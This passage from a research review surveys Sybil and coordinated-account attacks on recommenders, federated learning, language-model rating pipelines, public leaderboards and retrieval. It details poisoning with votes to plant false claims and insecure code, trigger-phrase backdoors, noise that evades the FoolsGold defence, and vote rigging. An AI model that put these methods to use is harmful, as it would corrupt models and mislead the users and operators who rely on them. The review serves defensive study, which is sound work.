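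The attackers also couldn't suppress a particular kind of video. Flagging every video with a particular tag reduced that tag's exposure no more than flagging the same number of random videos, because the filter's setting depends on how many videos people flag, not which ones.

De Toni and colleagues propose giving each user a separate setting, based only on that user's own flags. A coalition of any size could then make the filter stricter only for its own members. Against the strongest attack, separate settings raised nDCG by about 0.3 compared with a shared setting, and cut the number of repeated videos by about 99%. Some of this gain is unrelated to the attack, because most people flag very little and a personal filter needs to remove only one or two of their 20 recommendations.

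The disadvantage is that the system can no longer learn from other users' complaints. The condition for choosing the setting now applies to a single user's history, so with a limit of 0.3% it can't be met until that user has at least 333 recorded interactions. A typical active user in the Kuaishou data watched over 4,600 videos in a month and passed this threshold within days, but a new user would have to start with a default setting. De Toni and colleagues suggest borrowing the settings of friends or similar users, which would again give an attacker some influence over new users. They tested all of this on past data with simulated coalitions and a recommender that didn't retrain, so the effects on a live platform could be quite different.

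### Coordination among genuine users

None of the attacks on the "Not Interested" button requires a fake account. Forty real people could agree on what to flag, and a few heavy users who dislike repeated videos could have a similar effect without coordinating. De Toni and colleagues also mention organised campaigns of negative reviews on the games platform Steam. They also mention a simulation in which music fans who controlled as little as 0.01% of the training data made a little-known artist much more visible by reordering their playlists.

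It may be common for users to try to influence what recommendation platforms show other people. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of these platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, for this purpose. Some users do this to help creators whose work they believe a platform suppresses.

Fedorova and colleagues show that mainstream users can improve recommendations by interacting with niche items. A recommender with data on only part of its users' preferences learns mainly the strongest patterns and may miss the tastes of a small group entirely. It then recommends popular items to people who would prefer niche ones. If enough mainstream users interact with a niche item, the pattern becomes strong enough for the system to learn. If they do this too much, the system will classify them as members of the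 small group and give them worse recommendations.

One experiment used data from Goodreads, a site where people record the books they read, and a recommender based on a small language model. In the simulation, 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular books each added one of ten niche books to their records, along with other books by the niche authors. Recommendations for readers of those niche books improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

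These readers look much like an attacker's accounts to the recommender because they record interest they don't have in order to change what others see. Proof of personhood would admit them all, and systems based on friendship, such as SumUp and Iolaus, would give them ordinary weight. A penalty on coordinated activity would apply to them as well as to the fake accounts. Li and colleagues advise operators to respond to signs of coordination with extra checks or delays before suppressing anything, because fans, civic campaigns and people sharing news of an emergency also act together.

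## Experiments on federated learning

In federated learning, an account, called a client, contributes to the average from its first round, whereas a fake profile on a film site has little influence until it resembles real users. To change what the model learns about one kind of input, an attacker only has to outweigh the honest clients with data of that kind, and there may be very few.

Fung and colleagues demonstrated this with ten honest clients and the MNIST images of handwritten digits. Each honest client held all the images of one digit, and together they trained a simple classifier for 3,000 rounds. The attacker then added clients that held images of 1s labeled as 7s.

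| Attacking clients | 1s read as 7s | 1s read correctly | Accuracy on the other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 96.5% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 35.9% | 60.7% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 0.0% | 88.8% |

Two of the twelve clients were attackers, but only one honest client had correctly labelled 1s, so the attackers outnumbered it two to one on that digit. Adding honest clients with other digits would have reduced the influence of the attackers and of that client about equally. The attackers trained in the normal way on mislabelled images, so their updates were probably of ordinary length, and clipping would have done little to stop them.

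One defence is to test each update on images with known labels and reject any update that makes the model worse. Fung and colleagues tried this with five Sybil identities and 10,000 test images. The Sybils failed the test, but so did nine of the ten honest clients, because an update from a client that has only seen 4s makes the model worse at recognising other digits.

### How FoolsGold works

The defence that Fung and colleagues propose, FoolsGold, needs no test images and no estimate of the number of attackers. It relies on the idea that Sybil identities with a common goal send similar updates, while honest clients with different data send more varied ones. The server gives each client a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies its update by that weight. It calculates the weights in five steps:

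1. **History.** The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far. A single update depends heavily on which examples the client happened to train on, but this randomness largely averages out over many rounds.
2. **Similarity.** The server compares the histories of every pair of clients by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For two histories a and b, it is a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖). The comparison uses only the "indicative features", meaning the parameters with the most influence on the model's answers, or gives these more weight than the rest.
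3. **Pardoning.** An honest client may happen to resemble a Sybil. Let vᵢ be client i's highest similarity to any other client. When the server scores client i against a client j with a higher value vⱼ, it multiplies their similarity by vᵢ/vⱼ. This reduces the penalty for client i but not for client j.
4. **Rescaling.** Each client's provisional weight α is 1 minus its highest remaining similarity. The server divides all these weights by the largest one, so that at least one client has full weight. This assumes that at least one client is honest.
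5. **Logit.** The server replaces each α with κ · (ln(α/(1 − α)) + 0.5), where κ is a setting that the operator chooses. It raises negative results to 0 and lowers results above 1 to 1.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so an attacker can't make two updates look different by scaling one up. The similarity between Sybils is rarely exactly 1, so without the logit step they could each keep a small weight. If each of 990 Sybils kept a weight of 0.05, together they would count for about as much as 50 honest clients.

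Suppose κ = 1 and two Sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other. An honest client's highest similarity is 0.1, to one of the Sybils. Pardoning multiplies this by 0.1/0.95, which leaves about 0.01. The provisional weights are therefore 0.05 for each Sybil and 0.99 for the honest client, and rescaling changes them to 0.051 and 1. The logit formula gives about −2.4 for the Sybils, so their final weight is 0. The honest client keeps a weight of 1.

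Now suppose the Sybils have a similarity of only 0.3. Pardoning reduces the honest client's similarity to about 0.03, and the rescaled weights are 0.72 for each Sybil and 1 for the honest client. The logit formula raises the Sybils' weight to about 1.5, which the server lowers to 1, so each Sybil has as much influence as the honest client.

With κ = 1, a client loses all its weight if its similarity after pardoning is above about 0.62, and keeps all of it below about 0.38. Rescaling shifts these thresholds slightly. Fung and colleagues prove that if all the Sybils are above the upper threshold and all the honest clients are below the lower one, training proceeds as if only the honest clients took part. An attacker who keeps the Sybils' similarity below 0.38 escapes the defence entirely.

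### What FoolsGold stopped

In the largest test, 990 Sybils tried to make the classifier label 1s as 7s, with only ten honest clients taking part. FoolsGold prevented the attack and kept the model accurate. A rule that needs an honest majority would fail here, but FoolsGold detects large groups more easily than small ones because they contain more similar pairs. When Fung and colleagues removed the logit step, the attack succeeded.

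Fung and colleagues tested whether FoolsGold still works when honest clients have similar data, which could make them look like Sybils. They used five Sybils and ten honest clients, on MNIST and on photographs of faces. They varied the overlap between clients' data from none, where each client held a single class, to complete, where all clients drew on the same mix. The attack succeeded on fewer than 1% of its targets in every combination. Even with complete overlap, honest clients trained on different random examples in each round, so their updates differed, while the mislabelled images gave the Sybils' updates a common pattern.

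Most of these tests left out two parts of the method, the history and the restriction to indicative features, which Fung and colleagues examined separately. In one test, the Sybils labelled a fifth of their data correctly and trained on one example at a time, which made their updates vary more. The attack succeeded only when the method left out the history.

*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) later reproduced the basic result on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. FoolsGold resisted Sybils much better than a plain average did.

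### Ways around FoolsGold

Fung and colleagues found that FoolsGold did worst against a single malicious client, which has no other attacker to resemble. In a test on records of network traffic, it also penalised an honest client that appeared to be colluding with the attacker. In another test, a single client tried to plant a backdoor in the digit classifier. The backdoor failed, but accuracy fell below 80% because the model stopped recognising many genuine 7s.

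Fung and colleagues suggest combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, which discards the updates farthest from the others. The combination, with Multi-Krum set to expect one attacker, stopped a lone attacker and a group of five Sybils at the same time, which neither method could do alone. But the operator again has to assume a number of attackers, in this case the number who act separately.

Sybils can also disguise their similarity with noise that cancels out. Suppose two Sybils both want to send the update (1, 0). One sends (1, 2) and the other sends (1, −2). The sum is still (2, 0), but their cosine similarity falls from 1 to −0.6. With more than two Sybils, each pair can use noise at right angles to the other pairs' noise.

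This attack succeeded on MNIST when FoolsGold compared all the parameters. It failed when FoolsGold compared only the most influential 10% or fewer. Many of the parameters correspond to the black areas around each digit, and noise there has no effect on the answers. When Fung and colleagues reduced the share to about 1%, honest clients looked more alike and accuracy fell. An attacker could presumably add noise to the influential parameters too, because it would also cancel out there.

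Clipping moderately reduces the effect of Sybils that add such noise, because the noise uses up part of the permitted length. Suppose that each Sybil sends an update of the maximum length C, and that the noise of different pairs is at right angles. By the thresholds above, each update can then have a component of 0.61C in the attacker's direction while the Sybil keeps its full weight. A hundred Sybils that add noise therefore have the same combined effect as 61 without noise would have if clipping were the only defence.

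Fung and colleagues also devised Sybils that adapt. Before each round, the Sybils calculate how similar their histories are to one another. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, they send a poisoned update, and otherwise they send noise. A lower threshold makes detection less likely but reduces the number of poisoned updates. If each Sybil sends poison in only a quarter of rounds, for example, the attacker needs four Sybils to match one honest client.

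FoolsGold detected the adaptive Sybils when they set their threshold above about 0.27. At 0.01, the strictest threshold shown, the attacker needed at least ten accounts for each honest client that held opposing data. Without FoolsGold, slightly more than one per opposing client would have been enough. Fung and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't know how many honest clients hold opposing data, so they can't easily judge how many accounts to create. Still, needing ten times as many accounts does little to stop an attacker who can create them in bulk.

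FoolsGold also has requirements that large systems may not meet. The server must receive each client's update separately, so the defence doesn't work with secure aggregation, which some of Google's Gboard models used. The server must also identify the same client across rounds and receive its updates often enough to build up a history. A strict rate limit slows this down, which makes similar behaviour among clients harder to detect. Under Gboard's 144-hour timer, a device's history would have contained at most eight updates after 5,000 rounds.

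Werthenbach and Pouwelse note that comparing every pair of clients is also slow in a large system. Fung and colleagues' prototype took less than 1.5 seconds with 50 clients, which form 1,225 pairs. The Gboard model for British English used at least 6,500 devices in each round, which form about 21 million pairs.

### Later attacks and defences

FoolsGold is harder to use without a central server. In decentralised learning, each participant combines its own model with those of its neighbours in a network. An attacker can connect each Sybil to a different honest participant, so each of those participants sees only one Sybil. That Sybil looks like a lone attacker, which is the case FoolsGold handles worst.

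Werthenbach and Pouwelse found that FoolsGold defended poorly in this setting and developed a successor, SybilWall. Participants in SybilWall also pass information about models to others at random, so they can detect similarities between Sybils that aren't all their neighbours. SybilWall gave more consistent results than existing defences in tests on four datasets. Attackers with fewer Sybils succeeded more often than attackers with many, so creating many accounts was counterproductive.

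Other researchers have made the attacks cheaper. Sybils that send ordinary-looking updates need data to train on, and an attacker may not have much. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe a way to produce it from the data of real clients that the attacker already controls:

1. The attacker trains a target model that makes the desired mistake, such as reading 1s as 7s, on relabelled data from the controlled clients.
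2. The attacker takes 32 genuine images of 7s from each of these clients.
3. An algorithm alters these images until normal training on them would move the shared model towards the target model.
4. The Sybils train on the altered images, which keep their original label of 7.

Zhu and colleagues simulated 50 clients, of which the attacker controlled 20. Each of the 20 created five Sybils, so 120 of the resulting 150 clients worked for the attacker. These 120 attacked only during the last 50 rounds. When the clients' data differed most, the final model put the target images in the attacker's chosen class 92% of the time on MNIST, 80% on a similar set of clothing images and 64% on CIFAR-10.

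Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of adding more controlled clients and more Sybils per controlled client. Adding controlled clients had the more immediate effect because they supplied more real data for the target model. But these tests used only a weighted average, which has no protection against Sybils, so they don't show whether the attack would get past FoolsGold. All the Sybils pursue the same target model, which may make their updates similar enough to detect.

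*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of FoolsGold. Tertulino and colleagues divided real hospital records among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. FoolsGold stopped Sybils that sent similar updates but failed when the attacker varied each Sybil's update. The experiment left out FoolsGold's optional weighting of indicative features, so it didn't test the complete method, but the result suggests that the weakness Fung and colleagues found on images of digits also exists in a more realistic task.

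In *FedLAD*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) treat combining updates as a linear algebra problem instead of looking for clusters of similar clients. They report that their method kept the success rate of targeted attacks low when 20% to 80% of clients were malicious, but they claim high accuracy only up to 50%. Above that share, the method may still prevent the attacker's chosen mistake but produce a less useful model.

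*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) mentions that an operator can also limit how many new clients join in each round. This prevents 990 Sybils from joining at once, but an attacker can add them gradually, and many fake applicants could take the places that honest newcomers need.

### How many attackers a large system faces

The tests described so far gave the attacker between 9% and 99% of the clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that such shares are unrealistic for large systems. Two of them worked at Google, whose phone keyboard, Gboard, had about a billion installations. An attacker with a quarter of these, the share some published attacks assume, would control 250 million phones.

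An attacker would have to buy phones, which Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate at about $25 each, or gain access to a network of hijacked ones. The attacker would also have to avoid antivirus software and Android's own checks, and keep the malicious code working as the app changed. The researchers add that anyone capable of this could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud.

They therefore propose much lower limits. Attackers who can only change the data on a device might control up to 0.1% of clients. Attackers who write their own updates might control up to 0.01%, because they have to take over the software, which is harder. For Gboard, these shares would still be a million phones and 100,000 phones.

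Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested untargeted poisoning, in which the attacker tries to make the model worse overall. They used two image datasets and one of shopping records, with between 1,000 and 34,000 clients. Within their limits, no attack reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point when the server used clipping, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean. Clipping protected about as well as the more complicated rules and took much less computation. In one long test, attackers who wrote their own updates made up 0.1% of clients for 5,000 rounds. Accuracy was unaffected with Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five percentage points with clipping.

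A cap on how many examples each client could train on also made data poisoning nearly harmless in most settings. The app itself can enforce this per-account limit, because an attacker who only changes the data doesn't control the app.

The results for plain averaging are less clear. On a dataset of handwritten characters, Shejwalkar and colleagues report in one place that attackers who wrote their own updates and made up 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy by about two percentage points, but in their introduction they report a fall from 83.4% to 73.4%.

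They explain the robustness of averaging by the server choosing only a few clients in each round, so that most rounds contain no attacker. With 50 clients per round, as in their experiments, and 0.01% of clients attacking, about one round in 200 contains an attacker. But they also say that a production system may use up to 5,000 clients per round, and then about 39% of rounds would contain one. Since one attacker can ruin an unprotected average, this explanation doesn't apply well to such a system. With clipping, the same attacker could contribute at most C/5,000 to the average, which supports their case for simple defences but not for having no defence.

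Their conclusion also covers only attacks on overall accuracy. A targeted attack, like the one on the digit 1, may only have to outweigh the few clients that hold relevant data. If 1,000 of Gboard's billion users wrote about a particular company, an attacker might need far fewer than 0.01% of all phones to change what the keyboard suggests after the company's name.

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the system already keeps fake clients out. They argue that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the company should improve its checks on devices before using federated learning. This is reasonable advice, but the assumption means that their limits apply only to attackers who take over real devices.

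### Why fake clients change the numbers

Cao and Gong replied in *MPAF* that an attacker doesn't need to take over real phones because emulated ones are cheap. But emulated phones have no real data, so they can't calculate what an honest update looks like, which most earlier attacks needed to get past a defence.

MPAF needs only the current model, which the server sends to every selected client. The attacker chooses a useless model w′, for example one with random parameters. In each round, every fake client sends

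λ · (w′ − w)

where w is the current shared model and λ is a large number, by default a million. This update points from the shared model towards the useless one. Since w′ stays the same, the fake clients always pull towards the same place, and their effect accumulates from round to round.

Cao and Gong tested attacks by fake clients on a system with 1,000 genuine ones. When the server combined updates with a plain average, ten fake clients were enough to reduce the model to random guessing. The trimmed mean did better, but on a set of shopping records it lost 32 percentage points of accuracy with 100 fake clients and 49 with 250, even though the server knew exactly how many fake clients there were and trimmed accordingly. Simpler attacks, which sent random noise or reversed the direction of the model's previous change, lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by at most four points with 100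 fake clients. Cao and Gong suspect that these attacks partly cancelled themselves out over time.

Clipping only partly protected the model. On the clothing images, the model was 85% accurate without an attack. With 100 fake clients and a trimmed mean, its best accuracy at any level of clipping was 68%. Stricter clipping reduced the attack's damage, but it also shortened honest updates and made the model less accurate.

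The two papers disagree more about how many attackers there are than about how well the defences work. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found attacks that worked against clipping when 10% of clients were malicious, but they consider 10% impossible in a large system. For an app with 1,000 users, an attacker needs 100 fake phones to match the attack in *MPAF*. For Gboard, the same ratio would require 100 million, all of which would have to pass Google's checks. Cao and Gong show that fake clients are dangerous if a system admits them, but they didn't test whether a real service would admit them.

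Mozaffari and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the argument for low numbers, studied an attacker between these two extremes. The attacker takes over a few real devices and uses their images to train a generator, which then produces data for many fake clients. With this data, the attacker can estimate what honest updates look like and send updates that differ from them as much as the server's defence allows.

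They tested this on CIFAR-10, divided among 1,000 clients, with 25 selected in each round. The table shows the model's accuracy under attack and the cost of the attack if a hijacked device costs $1 and one in 100 of these devices has the app.

| Real devices taken over | Accuracy with clipping, 10% of clients malicious | Assumed cost | Accuracy with a median, 20% of clients malicious | Assumed cost |
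|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | $112 | 32.8% | $251 |
| 1 | 49.5% | $111 | 13.3% | $250 |
| 3 | 46.2% | $300 | 11.7% | $300 |
| 5 | 44.8% | $500 | 11.5% | $500 |
| All malicious clients | 41.7% | $10,000 | 10.6% | $20,000 |

In a similar setup without an attack, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 86.6% accuracy with clipping and 84.2% with a median. Random guessing would give 10%.

With a median, an attacker who had taken over one device and added 249 fake clients did nearly as much damage as one who had taken over 200 devices. The single device held no images at all from three of the ten classes and only one picture of an aeroplane, which the generator mostly copied with small variations. Even such poor data was enough. (The first row understates what data-free clients might achieve, because they used the method from *MPAF* and the others used a stronger one.)

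These results weaken one part of the argument that attackers would control only a small share of clients. Taking over 10% of the phones in a large system may be too expensive for anyone, but an attacker who can add fake clients needs only a handful of real ones. The expense therefore protects a system only if the system can also tell fake devices from real ones, as Mozaffari and colleagues think Gboard and Siri can.

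Shejwalkar and colleagues consider small groups of institutions, such as hospitals or banks, an unlikely target for attackers who write their own updates, because contracts bind the institutions and professionals maintain their software. They also found that false data from an institution's customers did no harm even to a plain average. But their argument assumes that every participant really is a hospital or a bank.

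Tertulino and colleagues tested four defences in a federation where an attacker can register fake hospitals. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean worked while the fake hospitals were a minority. Clipping stopped fake hospitals only if they sent random updates. All four failed when half of the participants were fake hospitals that had trained on real records with the outcomes reversed.

Tertulino and colleagues then admitted only hospitals with a credential from a recognised authority. The model performed as well as it did without an attack, even when 60% of applicants were fake. This check couldn't stop a genuine hospital from reversing its own patients' recorded outcomes. When they combined the check with the median, the system withstood both attacks.

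## Experiments on user ratings that train or rank language models

Hillel and colleagues studied an attacker who could only write prompts and vote on a chatbot's responses. This attacker has much less control than one in federated learning, who can send the server any update, because the model writes the responses being rated. They tested whether a large number of honest votes would dilute a few malicious ones, as many researchers expected, and whether training on votes changes a model's tone more than its knowledge, as many also believed.

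### Planting claims with votes

The attacker first has to get the model to state the false claim. In Hillel and colleagues' method, the attacker prompts the model to pick at random between an ordinary statement and a false one, then approves the false one whenever it appears.

The random choice matters because training on votes makes approved answers more likely. A roughly even choice works because the attacker would have nothing to approve if the model never stated the claim, and approval would change very little if it always did. GPT-5 produced the attacker's statement in 43% of its responses, and two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B-beta, did so in 47% and 68%. In a stronger version of the attack, the prompt also includes the question that other users might later ask, which helps the model connect it with the claim.

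For the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 rated responses. They poisoned 10% of these and took the rest from a public dataset. They used KTO, which trains a model on individual approvals and disapprovals. They then questioned the model without the attacker's instructions, either offering it a choice of answers or letting it reply freely. The table shows how often it gave the attacker's answer.

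| What the attacker planted | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 51% to 65% (5% before) | Largely failed |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | Largely failed |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The result for the invented animal is less dramatic than it looks, because the model had to choose between two statements and random choice would pick the false one half the time. The basic attack took the model from confidently rejecting the false claim to choosing it about as often as chance, and adding the question produced a modest preference for it. When Hillel and colleagues put false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do, the model chose the false claim 97% of the time.

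In the open-ended tests, which are closer to how people use a chatbot, the model usually relied on its existing knowledge. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it made the false claims in only 16% of its answers. Insecure code was easier to plant. As the attacker intended, 60% of the model's solutions skipped a standard check on a website's identity. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening an existing behavior is easier than introducing a new concept that contradicts the model's knowledge.

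The attacks hardly changed the model's score on a short test of general knowledge, so an operator who watched only such scores would miss them. The training method made a large difference. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the attack reached only about 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. These effects are far smaller than those under KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call them comparable.

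### A hundred votes among ten thousand

Hillel and colleagues also varied the numbers of poisoned and ordinary ratings. In the main test, with 200 poisoned ratings and 1,800 ordinary ones, the model chose the false financial news 81% of the time. With 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, it did so 73% of the time. The attack remained nearly as effective when the poisoned share fell from 10% to 1%, so its success depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned ratings.

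Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings on other subjects push in unrelated directions and hardly oppose them. This may explain the apparent conflict with the bound kC/m, by which 100 accounts with one rating each should matter less as the total grows.

Training in small batches probably contributes too. The system adjusts the model after each batch instead of averaging all the ratings at once. The batches here effectively contained 33 examples, and in the multiple-choice tests the system went through the data once, so each example supplied 1/33 of one adjustment. This was true with both 2,000 examples (about 61 adjustments) and 10,100 examples (about 306), so 100 poisoned ratings added up to about three whole adjustments in either case. The bound holds within each batch, but a larger dataset adds more batches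 without reducing the attacker's total.

Clipping doesn't help against votes, but a rate limit can make the attack harder. If only five ratings per account count, an attacker needs 20 accounts to supply 100. Honest users might also cancel the attack by asking about the same subject and rejecting the false claim. The experiments hardly tested this, because the ordinary ratings came from a general dataset and presumably included few, if any, about the attacker's headlines.

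Hillel and colleagues simulated the whole pipeline, using scripts to assemble the training examples and assign the votes. The false claims covered only two invented animals and four pieces of financial news. They tested no commercial system, and acknowledge that such systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. An operator might, for example, discard ratings from conversations in which the user told the model what to say. The posts by OpenAI and Cursor describe no cap per account, so they give no basis for estimating how many accounts the attack would need on those companies' systems.

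### Evidence from poisoned documents

A much larger experiment found the same pattern in the text language models first learn from. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase.

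The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

This evidence applies only partly to ratings. Someone who poisons a document writes all of its text, while a rater has to get the model to produce the text. A trigger phrase is also unlikely to occur in clean data, so clean data doesn't teach the model to respond to it differently, but a false claim about a real company has to compete with what the model has learned about that company. Finally, much of the training text comes from the public web, where an attacker can publish 250 pages without opening an account with the model's developer.

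Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the gibberish attack survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. An attacker who plants a trigger in a model that keeps learning may therefore have to keep poisoning its training data.

Their fine-tuning tests, in which a finished model trains further on a smaller set of examples, are closer to learning from ratings, although the attacker still wrote the answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Results for GPT-3.5 Turbo were similar.

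### Votes that rank models

Users' votes also rank language models on public leaderboards, where a high place brings publicity and customers. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. It calculates scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a model with score r beats one with score s with probability

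1/(1 + 10^((s − r)/400))

A 100-point lead, for example, means winning about 64% of the time. The site computes the scores that best fit all the votes.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated an attack using about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker has to know which model wrote each answer. A simple classifier that counted the words in an answer could recognise most models with more than 95% accuracy if the attacker chose suitable prompts. The simulated attacker voted only when the target model seemed to be one of the two being compared. The table shows what it took to move some of the models up the leaderboard.

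| Change in rank | Votes | Prompts entered |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs so many prompts because a particular model appears in only about one pair in 65.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested an attack that votes on every pair the attacker sees, including pairs without the target, the model the attacker wants to promote. Chatbot Arena fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank. The simplest example is a vote against the model just above the target. In an idealised test where the attacker knew every model's name, 20,000 votes raised the target by about ten places on average. An attacker who saw the same number of pairs but manipulated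 only those that included the target raised it by about four places.

In a more realistic test with 25 models, the attacker had to rely on an imperfect classifier. Voting on every pair raised four target models by two to nine places when the attacker had the record of past votes, and by one to four places with only the published scores.

### What logins and rate limits change

Huang and colleagues give a formula for the cost of an attack. Suppose that it takes N actions, meaning prompts or votes, and that the site allows L actions per account. The cost is

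⌈N/L⌉ · (cost of an account) + N · (cost of an action) + (cost of the classifier)

Without defences, an attacker needs only one account, and each action costs almost nothing. The attack therefore costs little more than the classifier, which cost about $440 in the experiments.

A login requirement raises the cost of an account, a rate limit lowers L, the number of actions allowed per account, and a CAPTCHA on each vote raises the cost of an action. The first two depend on each other, because an attacker needs only one account if there is no rate limit, and a rate limit does little if new accounts are free. Together they can be a real obstacle. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 206,000 prompts, which would require 2,060 accounts at 100 actions each. But an attacker who votes on every pair needs fewer actions, and 20,000 votes would require only 200 accounts.

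Huang and colleagues also suggest rejecting repeated prompts. In their setup, each new prompt needs its own classifier, at about $2.20, so classifiers for the 206,000 prompts would cost about $450,000. But the classifier that Min and colleagues built also worked on prompts it hadn't seen in training, so an attacker may not need to pay this.

A site can also look for accounts with unusual voting patterns. This catches an attacker who votes at random whenever the target is absent, but not one who votes according to the published ranking in those cases. Huang and colleagues show that a site could expose such an attacker by publishing slightly inaccurate scores, though this would also mislead honest visitors. Min and colleagues found that an attacker could evade most detection by casting about 20% of votes normally, while giving up less than 15% of the gain in rank.

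Any such test needs a minimum number of votes from an account, so it acts much like a rate limit: an attacker with enough accounts can keep each one below that number. For this reason, Min and colleagues also tried a filter that ignores accounts and discards individual votes with unlikely results. When the filter removed every vote for a model whose expected probability of losing was above 70%, the attacks on every pair still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten at a 90% threshold.

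Chatbot Arena has described its defences in a public policy. In January 2025 it already had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Its operators knew of no attempts to manipulate the rankings. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) notes that another site, the Open LLM Leaderboard, accepted models only from people with an account on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, but that these accounts were easy to create. Huang and colleagues concede that no defence can reliably stop a wealthy attacker from hiring many real people to vote.

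### Honest votes and copied models

Users can manipulate rankings without voting dishonestly. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a public set of over 100,000 votes from the same site, covering 55 models, to simulate users who always vote for the better answer but choose prompts that suit the target model. Adding votes on Hungarian prompts, for example, moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. The largest gains came with up to 10,000 extra votes, but 500 were enough to move some models. These users don't need to know which model wrote which answer, and a system that looks for dishonest votes would not detect them.

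The models on a leaderboard can also be a kind of Sybil identity. A company can raise its model's rank by submitting several copies of another model that usually loses to its own but beats its rivals' models. Limits on voters' accounts don't prevent this. Adding ten copies raised some models by up to 15 places, and combining copies with well-chosen prompts raised one by 45. Fleisig and colleagues tested a scoring rule that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It reduced the largest gain from copies to eight places but slightly increased the average gain.

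They also found that the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard. On a leaderboard with 100,000 votes, moving a model up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes. The same proportion would be about 100,000 manipulated votes on the site's main text leaderboard, which has over five million votes. Models just below a cluster of close competitors are easier to move.

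A large leaderboard seems to get more protection from its size than a model trained on ratings does. This is probably because all the honest votes on a leaderboard help determine the scores of the same few hundred models. Honest ratings of a chatbot's answers are spread over many subjects, so few of them may concern the claim an attacker wants to plant.

### Colluding text that doesn't look alike

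An operator could look for accounts that submit similar prompts or approve similar answers, much as FoolsGold looks for similar updates. Lee and Kim (2026) show in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* how easily an attacker can vary the wording. They studied retrieval, in which a language model looks up passages to answer a question. Retrieval involves no training, but the attacker likewise needs several texts that support the same false claim and seem independent.

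A small language model wrote six passages for each question, all supporting the same wrong answer. In some groups of six, the passages were near-copies of each other, and in others the wording varied. A filter that measured the overlap in words caught every group of near-copies and none of the varied groups. A filter that compared meanings caught 86% of the varied groups but flagged 1.8% of genuine pairs of passages on the same topic. At a looser setting, it caught 99% of the varied groups but flagged 12% of the genuine pairs. A third filter, which looked for unusually predictable text, flagged over 95% of both kinds of group, though it might also flag much genuine writing.

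The varied passages were more persuasive as well as harder to detect. Lee and Kim gave a 72-billion-parameter model the six false passages, two that supported the correct answer, and two others. The model gave the attacker's answer to 4% of the questions when the false passages were near-copies, and to 23% when their wording varied. Hillel and colleagues' attack on ratings worked equally well in multiple choice, and slightly better in open-ended answers, when they used several differently worded prompts instead of one.

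## What fake accounts cost and what identity checks add

Lee and Kim's varied passages show that an operator can't rely on recognising a coalition by its writing, but it can instead try to make accounts expensive. The attacks on leaderboards needed between 200 and 2,060 accounts, and whether that is an obstacle depends on the price of each account. Researchers at the University of Cambridge have tracked a large part of that price since 2024.

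### The price of a phone verification

Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone number and open the account once the user enters it. Vendors sell a way around this check. They keep thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers, receive the code on one and pass it to the buyer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) presents the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which records the daily price of such verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The platforms include OpenAI as well as social networks, marketplaces and banks, according to COTSI's *Methodology*.

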